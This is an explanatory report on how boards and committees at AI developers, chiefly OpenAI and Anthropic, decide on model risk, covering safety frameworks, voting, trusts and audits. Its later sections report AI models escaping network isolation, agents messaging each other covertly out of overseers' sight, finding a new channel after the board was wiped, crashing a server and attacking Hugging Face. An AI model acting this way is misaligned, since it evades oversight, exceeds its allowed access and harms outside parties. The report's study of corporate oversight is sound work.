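# How company boards and committees decide on AI risk: minutes, voting and independent audit

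## What do boards and committees decide about AI risk?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train, use and sell. At least a dozen have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under this policy, engineers test each model, a committee of managers reviews the results, and an executive decides. The board of directors, which ranks above the executive, is legally responsible for overseeing the company and can replace its chief executive. Boards often give particular subjects to a board committee, a small group of directors with a defined task or power.

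The harms that boards and committees consider are large. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

### Four decisions about one model

A company makes at least four decisions about a model, and different people may make each one. Public debate tends to focus on the decision to release it.

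Managers decide first whether to train the model, and later whether to continue. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that an AI system can do harm while it is still in training, whereas an aircraft endangers people only once it flies. They want developers to do most of their risk work before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and a release deadline creates commercial pressure to compromise on safety. Under the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), no frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) should continue without structured safety documentation. For now, OpenAI only aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about risk, of the kind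 engineers use in aviation and nuclear power.

The next decision is whether to use a model internally. Employees may give a new model access to the company's code, messages and computer systems long before customers see it, and the company may never release it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) concluded that existing outside checks largely did not cover the risks of internal use. That has begun to change at OpenAI, which in November 2026 signed agreements giving four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

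A release decision makes the model available outside the company. It usually comes with a date, a marketing plan and expected revenue, which is why most of the pressure comes at this stage. A company can release a model to a few trusted customers or to everyone. OpenAI's framework may require another review of an existing model if the company wants to let customers retrain it or to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

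The last decision is to stop or restrict a model after something has gone wrong. On 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI got past the company's network isolation through a configuration flaw and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. A committee cannot meet that quickly, so the company has to decide in advance who may give the order. Restarting is a separate decision, made while each idle day costs money and the people who want to resume have time to make their case.

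OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with a staff advisory group and overseen by a board committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions go to these bodies and who chooses them.

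### How a decision travels upward

OpenAI's framework describes the process in enough detail to follow step by step. The text dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, so details may change. The steps follow a common order in risk management.

The process begins before a release, when the test team runs automated tests on the model and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" that the company has already set. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the scores, with any context needed to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. The team has no formal say in the release, but it has influence because everyone above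 it works from its account.

The report goes to a management committee, a group of executives or staff that reviews or advises on decisions below the board. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Its members can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper testing, for instance by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff must write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protection insufficient and proposes other conditions. If the scores stayed below the threshold, the SAG may recommend no further action.

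OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the company's leaders, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The leaders can also decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by delaying its own.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, receives the SAG's recommendation and the reasons for it, accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and makes the final decision on whether to launch.

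The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes last. Its members can see the process, review decisions and demand reports from the executives. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This is a veto, not a required approval. If the SSC had to approve launches, it could stop one by not acting, but nothing in the 2025 framework makes a launch wait for the SSC, so a launch goes ahead if nobody intervenes.

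*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews twelve developers and credits only three with oversight by a board-level risk committee. One of those three scored low because its board received the safety reports but had no dedicated committee.

### Managing, overseeing and the information gap

Managers run a company, and directors oversee them. Directors ask whether the people who choose the tests and write the safeguards have a sound process, and whether their conclusions follow from the evidence, but don't do that work themselves. Campos and colleagues add that the senior managers who make risk decisions should not be the ones who advise on them, since otherwise deadlines and performance targets will shape the advice. The widely used Three Lines Model assigns these roles across a whole company. The people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks,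 specialists in fields such as security and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups and answer to the board.

Most directors are part-time. They come to scheduled meetings, read papers that managers have prepared, and ask questions. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting information asymmetry, sometimes severe, in which managers know far more about the company than the directors who oversee them. Directors may rely on what managers tell them unless they see "red flags", or signs of trouble, in which case company law expects them to make inquiries. But directors may also depend on managers for the information that would reveal those signs.

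Directors can be misinformed even if no manager lies. Campos and colleagues note that people at each level of a company have reasons to pass on good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to judge a risk. The losses compound with each handover. Suppose, for illustration, that test results go from testers to a management committee, then to an executive, then to the board, and that people pass on half of the doubtful findings each time. Only one in eight of those findings would reach the directors.

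Directors can ask for the original reports or hire their own advisers. Larcker and colleagues also expect AI tools to narrow the gap between what directors and management know, by letting directors search company records themselves instead of waiting for a prepared summary. They warn that directors would need much more time to prepare, and that boards might not want unlimited access, because a director who finds a warning sign may have a legal problem if nobody follows it up.

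### Records, meeting rules and audits

Minutes are the approved written record of a meeting. They show who attended, what the members considered and what they decided. The person who drafts them, often a company secretary or lawyer, chooses how much of the discussion to include. Directors can also act by written consent, signing a document instead of meeting. This is quick and suits routine business, but the directors may never discuss the matter together, and the record may contain little more than a resolution and signatures.

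A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a decision to count. If a committee of five has a quorum of three and decides by a majority of those present, two members can decide for all five. Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest, such as a large shareholding in a company that would profit from the launch. If two of the five recuse themselves and do not count towards the quorum, the other three must all attend to reach it.

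*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes a loose and a strict meaning of "internal audit". Loosely, it is any check that a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance, and here, it is a team that checks its own company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. In an external audit, an outside body checks the company's claims or controls against stated criteria, as when an accounting firm compares a company's financial statements with an accounting standard.

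Gomez and colleagues distinguish three types of audit. Model audits check whether tests reflect what the model can do. Audits of the systems around the model check whether, for example, monitoring would catch misuse. Governance audits cover release procedures, the power to override them and the board's own oversight. Outside evaluators at AI companies had mostly examined models, and in late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone outside was checking governance. The distinction matters for a release decision because an evaluator can measure a model's hacking ability accurately without learning whether the directors saw the measurement.

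### An example: five directors and ten days

In an invented case, a company plans to launch a new model in ten days. Its safety framework sets a danger threshold of 60 completed attacks in a set of 100 test cyberattacks. A model that reaches the threshold needs additional safeguards before release, and those would take weeks to build. The new model completed 57. The company's management committee has recommended the launch and the chief executive supports it, but a board committee must approve it first, unlike in OpenAI's written path. The board committee has five part-time members, a quorum of three and a simple majority rule. Its members have received a short summary of the tests.

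The model passed on paper, but its score is uncertain. If the 100 test attacks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the standard error of the score is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% range is then roughly 47% to 67%, and the threshold is well inside it. The score may also be too low for reasons other than chance. OpenAI regards any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities, because people keep finding better tools and techniques for drawing them out.

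The chief executive could reasonably reply that the company fixed the threshold before it knew the score, and that a threshold is no longer a rule if the company moves it whenever a result comes close. The threshold of 60 may already allow for error. A competitor may have released a similar model, in which case holding this one back would protect fewer people. The directors could reasonably accept these points and approve the release, refuse and ask for deeper tests that would make the company miss the launch date, or allow release to a small group of customers.

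Constantin reported that OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026 after a model called Astra was found to have neared the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

The process in this example can fail even if every test is conducted and reported honestly. The chief executive could telephone three of the five directors before the meeting and settle the matter, so that the formal review only ratifies a decision made outside the procedure. If the committee refused, managers could come back two days later with a slightly different paper, and keep doing so until a tired majority agreed. If the minutes recorded only that the committee discussed safety and approved the launch, no auditor could later establish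 whether the directors knew that the score was 57 against a limit of 60, or whether anyone had objected.

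## How do the leading AI companies divide these decisions?

Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic make ordinary release decisions. Directors are told about these decisions and can intervene, but most launches do not need their approval. The companies differ more in who chooses the directors. Anthropic also has one written exception in which its executives cannot proceed on their own.

OpenAI works under two published documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets California and European Union laws on advanced AI. Anthropic's main document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which it rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised several times since. The RSP divides the work between the chief executive, the board, a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is the employee in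 charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without shares in Anthropic that elects part of its board. The voting rules appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the assessment? | Test staff write the reports and the SAG reviews them | Staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues comment on it |
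| Who makes the release decision? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who can block it? | The board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a release | The board and the LTBT must approve if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing; otherwise the board has only its general power over executives |
| Who appoints and removes these people? | Company leaders appoint the SAG; the board can replace the chief executive | The LTBT elects most directors and the founders' votes decide the rest; the board can replace the chief executive |
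| What must the company write down? | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail | The evidence, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it |
| Does staff dissent reach the board? | The SSC has regular contact with safety staff; the 2026 framework contains no route to the board for an individual objection | Internal comments go to the board with each Risk Report, and the board gets quarterly updates on complaints |

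### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Preparedness Framework has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level could make known routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the "Critical" level could open new ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. These requirements limit what executives may do, but they also decide, on the SAG's advice, which safeguards are sufficient.

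The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, sets a much lower threshold for harm than the company's Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so OpenAI must assess some risks that fall far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Suppose the case for releasing a model that is good at hacking depends on a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If OpenAI documents this and attackers later find a reliable way around the filter, staff can cite the document when asking the company to reopen the decision. Without that record, managers could argue that the filter was never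 essential. Advice from outside experts is optional, since OpenAI commits only to using it where "available and appropriate".

OpenAI also reports that it has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had. The same caution would probably trigger the extra safeguards at the invented company whose model completed 57 attacks against a limit of 60. However, the framework does not make this practice a rule for every close result.

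The SAG, several senior managers and the company's executives can all propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the SSC "for oversight" and publishes them with reasons within 30 days. As with launches, the committee can object to a change, but OpenAI does not wait for its approval. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had announced an integrated framework for model launches that the SSC would approve. OpenAI has not necessarily broken that promise, because it was about launch rules and the 2026 text is about legal obligations. But an outsider can no longer tell from the 2026 text which rules need the committee's consent.

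Because of European law, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, also oversees these risks for EU purposes and is told about the same important changes as the SSC. The framework has no procedure for a disagreement between the Irish directors and the SSC over the same model.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. It sets out what the models can do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with the comments attached and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. The procedure has no tie-breaker if they disagree.

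The board and the LTBT receive the report, the decision and the internal comments only after this. The comments include objections that the executives read and did not accept, which a summary written by managers might leave out. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted final report, so managers would find it hard to give the directors a more favorable version without someone noticing.

Directors may read this material late, because Anthropic does not produce a Risk Report for each release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must also publish one within 30 days for an internal model that poses much greater risks of automated research or of serious misbehaviour by the model itself. But the policy requires Anthropic to send internal comments to directors only as part of the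 Risk Report procedure, not for these separate analyses.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company can argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose a similar risk. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

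This argument deserves more suspicion than others because every developer can use it at the same time, each pointing to the rest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards could fall across the industry as a result. The weak point of Anthropic's rule is its trigger, which depends on whether the argument played a "major" role. The policy leaves judgment calls on its interpretation to the RSO, who may therefore decide whether a decision stays with the RSO and the chief executive or moves up to the board. Directors could challenge that judgment, since they receive the report in any case, but by then the executives have already approved it.

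Anthropic's policy used to leave less to judgment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version contains a narrower commitment. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

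The change makes a director's job harder. Under the old rule, a director could ask whether the protections were ready, and a "no" settled the matter. Now the director has to judge an argument about risks, benefits and competitors that the executives have already accepted. Defenders of the change can say that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue.

Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to any of several recipients, including the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not the company found them justified, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The system covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the company followed every step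 and still reached the wrong answer has to rely on the comments attached to the Risk Report.

### How the trust elects directors

The LTBT's trustees use a single share to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a special class of stock for the trust, Class T, at the close of an early funding round. The share pays no dividends, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it has no expiry date.

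The trust has five seats, and in late October 2026 one of them was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This protects the trustees from shareholders, but also means that no outside group can vote them out at the end of a term. Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about AI safety, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) he calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

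The trust has not always chosen a majority of the sitting directors. Before the share sale the board had seven seats, of which the trust could fill four, ordinary shareholders two and investors with preferred shares one. The trust had left one of its seats vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. loops found that the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees' vacancy therefore let the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to oversee, decide any vote that split the board evenly.

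Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a different arrangement after the sale, in which the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to the article. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, confirms that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires all the committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts companies that one shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

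If this account is right, the trust can choose three of the seven directors on its own and needs the committee's agreement to choose a fourth. The registration statement describes the trust as "generally" having authority over a majority of the board, which is consistent with such a condition.

The founders have their own special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Seven founders own the share jointly through a company, with one vote each, so any four can decide how to use it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining in the company.

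These powers don't let the trustees stop a launch themselves, except in the case of marginal risk. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the filing that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The trust would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with others who agreed, and those directors would then have to win a board vote. This could take weeks, while a release decision may take days, so the trust is better placed to choose careful directors in advance than to settle an urgent dispute.

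Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both of them. But the approval steps in the Responsible Scaling Policy involve the full board and the trust, and give this committee no decision of its own.

### How the trust's powers can change

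The rules for changing the trust are only partly public. loops read the company's charter as it stood before the share sale and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes of shareholders. The trust also operates under a separate agreement that Anthropic has not published, and loops presumes that this agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

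After reading the full filing for the share sale, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This fits with another new class of stock, Class E, which Anthropic issues to non-founder employees and which carries votes only on "certain limited matters". If he is right, the trust's independence from the executives depends on whether employees would side with it in a serious dispute.

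OpenAI's history suggests that Anthropic's employees might not support its trustees in a dispute. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had every legal power it needed, but Altman returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) describes as an unprecedented employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. One case cannot show what Anthropic's staff would do, and they might well support the trustees if the dispute were plainly about safety. But many of them hold or expect to hold valuable stakes in the company, as OpenAI's employees did.

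Some of the trust's powers are easier to change than its share. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust the right to approve a Risk Report in the case of marginal risk and, since April 2026, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to this policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the LTBT. After consulting the trustees, the board could therefore remove these rights over their objection. The trustees' only remaining defence would be to replace directors who voted for the change.

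The balance also shifts if the founders leave and their special share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each with a three-year term. Companies have used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer who can replace only a third of the directors each year needs two elections to gain a majority. The same delay would protect directors who had become careless about safety.

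### Founder control at Meta and xAI

The published frameworks of other large developers also leave release decisions with managers. Microsoft's 2025 framework left the final decision on a high-risk model to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, while internal audit and the board oversaw the process. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body, such as one of its internal safety councils, to find the safety case for a dangerous model adequate before general release. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. All three companies may have changed these clauses since.

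At Meta, the distribution of votes may matter more than the wording of the framework. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, has a majority of the votes because his special shares carry ten votes each, while most investors' shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction x of all the shares in this ten-vote form, he has 10x votes and everyone else has 1 − x, so he wins every vote once x is above 1/11, or about 9%. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

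A founder with a majority of the votes can choose the directors, who choose the members of each board committee. Stock exchange rules generally treat a director as independent if he or she does not work for the company or have significant business with it, so an independent director can still owe the seat to the founder. If a safety committee at such a company had a written veto over every release, the founder could not overrule it directly. But the members would know when they voted that the founder could decline to renominate those who blocked a release and choose others before the next model was ready.

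Such a committee still has some value, because replacing directors takes time and attracts attention, and a director who resigned in protest could do a founder real damage. Founder control can also protect a cautious decision. Investors could not vote out Zuckerberg or Musk for delaying a profitable model, while the chief executive of an ordinary company might lose the job. Anthropic makes a similar case for its own founders, whom it calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But when a founder has control, the committee's power depends on the judgment of the person it most needs to be able to refuse.

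One important difference between Anthropic's design and Meta's is that Anthropic's founders, who also have a majority of the ordinary votes, cannot use them to elect the trust's directors. Public investors have little influence in either company. Anthropic warns in its filing that buyers of its ordinary shares will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

Founder control is becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years as public companies. Those returns measure share prices, and a company can reward its shareholders while taking risks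 that could harm other people.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It scores twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. For each score, the study quotes the relevant text and explains the reasoning.

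The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

The gap between the median company and one that copied the best of its peers was widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median company scored 20% there, while the company that copied its peers would have scored 75%. For risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that this is because companies can take governance practices from older industries, while parts of the science of measuring AI risk do not exist yet. A company may therefore have a better excuse for not estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack than for not naming the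 person who makes the decision.

Oversight and audit were among the weakest areas. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive specifically responsible for risk, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a related role and scored 25%. The median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

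Two of the researchers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, had helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria are based on, so companies lost marks for departing from a standard that the graders' own colleagues had helped design. The scoring involved judgment, and companies got more credit for having a commitment than for its quality. The results predate Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so they do not rank the companies' current arrangements.

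The study's main limit is that it grades documents and cannot measure conduct. A company could score close to zero because it never published its strict practices, or score well for an excellent procedure that it ignores. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. The missing techniques matter more than the delay because leaving them out could make a model look safer than it was, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the policy.

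## What has OpenAI's board safety committee done with its power?

By May 2026, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, according to its chair's sworn testimony. It had also held up other models by asking for more data. This suggests that directors can delay a release, and it is evidence of what the committee has done, which scores for published frameworks cannot provide. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why, and it has described its most important decisions of 2026 with little mention of the committee's part in them.

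### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training a new flagship model. OpenAI's *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee* (2024) lists four directors as the committee's leaders: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security, also joined. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety procedures.

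Altman and the five employees were therefore reviewing procedures that they ran. They knew the subject well but had reasons not to find serious fault. Altman was still a member that summer when Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee, OpenAI said at the time.

After the review, the committee recommended that it become an independent oversight body, and the board agreed. In September 2024 Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. OpenAI's announcement did not mention that Altman had left the committee, but *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported it.

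The committee also gained the power to delay a release until managers had dealt with its concerns. It shared this power with the full board, where Altman kept his seat. Managers would brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model. It had already reviewed those of o1, which OpenAI launched that month, but the company did not say whether the review had changed anything about the launch.

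### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2025 OpenAI wanted a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. Because it had started as a nonprofit, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. Their agreements with OpenAI, from late October 2025, left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's stock, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions his office had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

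The SSC became a committee of the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and Encode, examines the agreements clause by clause. The groups consider the restructuring a loss for the public but credit the attorneys general with keeping safety decisions under the nonprofit's control.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What OpenAI has not made public |
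|---|---|---|
| Approval | The SSC has a contractual right to approve company actions on safety and security | The contract, and which actions it covers |
| Halting a release | The SSC can require safeguards, up to stopping a release | Which models it has delayed, and why |
| The chair | The chair sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe all meetings of the company's board | What the chair has learned or challenged there |
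| Directors' duty | On safety and security, company directors consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | How the company decides what counts as a safety or security question |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much of this goes to the SSC |

The right of approval could give the committee much more power than the veto in OpenAI's safety framework, because a launch would have to wait for the committee's decision. The agreements are newer than the framework, so their terms probably take precedence. But without the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the right applies to every major release, only to disputed ones, or also to training and internal use.

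Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in the same article that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, but could also turn out to be just words on paper.

### Two formal delays

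Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", he said, in a transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that many other times, members asked for information or more data before their final review, and waiting for it delayed the model. He added that the company had not pushed back.

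Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Some confidentiality is justified, since explaining publicly why directors held back a model could reveal its weaknesses to attackers, and members may speak more freely in private. But Kolter gave the number of formal delays in open court without any known harm, so OpenAI could probably publish at least a yearly count.

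His mention of a "final review" also suggests that some launches wait for the committee in practice, whether or not the framework requires its approval.

The number of delays is hard to interpret. The committee had been independent for 20 months, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many models it had reviewed, how long the delays lasted or whether the company improved any safeguards as a result. A two-day wait for a missing document and a two-month wait for a working filter would each count as one delay. The lack of pushback could mean managers respect the committee, or it could mean the committee has asked only for things they were willing to give. Kolter spoke of requests, and there is no public example of the committee ordering a halt that managers opposed.

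The requests for data may have had more effect than the formal delays. A director can ask for another test without accusing anyone of carelessness, and managers find it awkward to argue that the board should know less. Such requests also leave less of a record, so a count of formal delays would understate the committee's influence.

### The Hugging Face incident

By coincidence, AI agents inside OpenAI began using an improvised message board on the day Kolter testified. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, and these should have been isolated from each other. Two months later, hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Not For Private Gain used press reports and OpenAI's disclosures to piece together what OpenAI's staff saw and did before the attack.

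| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents working on separate tasks exchanged messages | A team noticed in May but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it and wiped the message board as a side effect |
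| 7 July | The agents found another way to communicate at about this time | The company resumed its hacking tests |
| Mid-July | The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible |

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before the attack. LASST and Encode have asked OpenAI to say. OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee the company's own investigation, which is separate from the one outside researchers carried out. This puts the members in an awkward position, because a full investigation would have to cover what they knew and, if they knew nothing, why nobody had told them.

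Some of these events look more important in hindsight than they did at the time. Few companies would expect staff to alert the board to messages that nobody understood, and directors normally leave technical judgments like the advice of 27 June to specialists. There was a stronger case for telling the board about the restart on 7 July. Staff had already linked suspicious activity to a hacking test, a server had since crashed, and someone had to decide that it was safe to continue.

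In November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, a rule about what the committee must be told might have prevented the attack, but if they missed the signs, they had nothing to report and the fault was in the monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on these tests, which is consistent with staff missing the signs. The advice of 27 June is harder to explain that way, because the responders had found the activity and linked it to the test.

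The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. About five part-time directors could not examine every case closely, so they need a rule for which cases managers must report to them and how soon.

No court has ruled on California's claims. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told AFP that the company had taken thorough and transparent steps to understand and correct its models' behaviour. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem all major AI developers face, according to the Lithuanian report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* on tv3.lt. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

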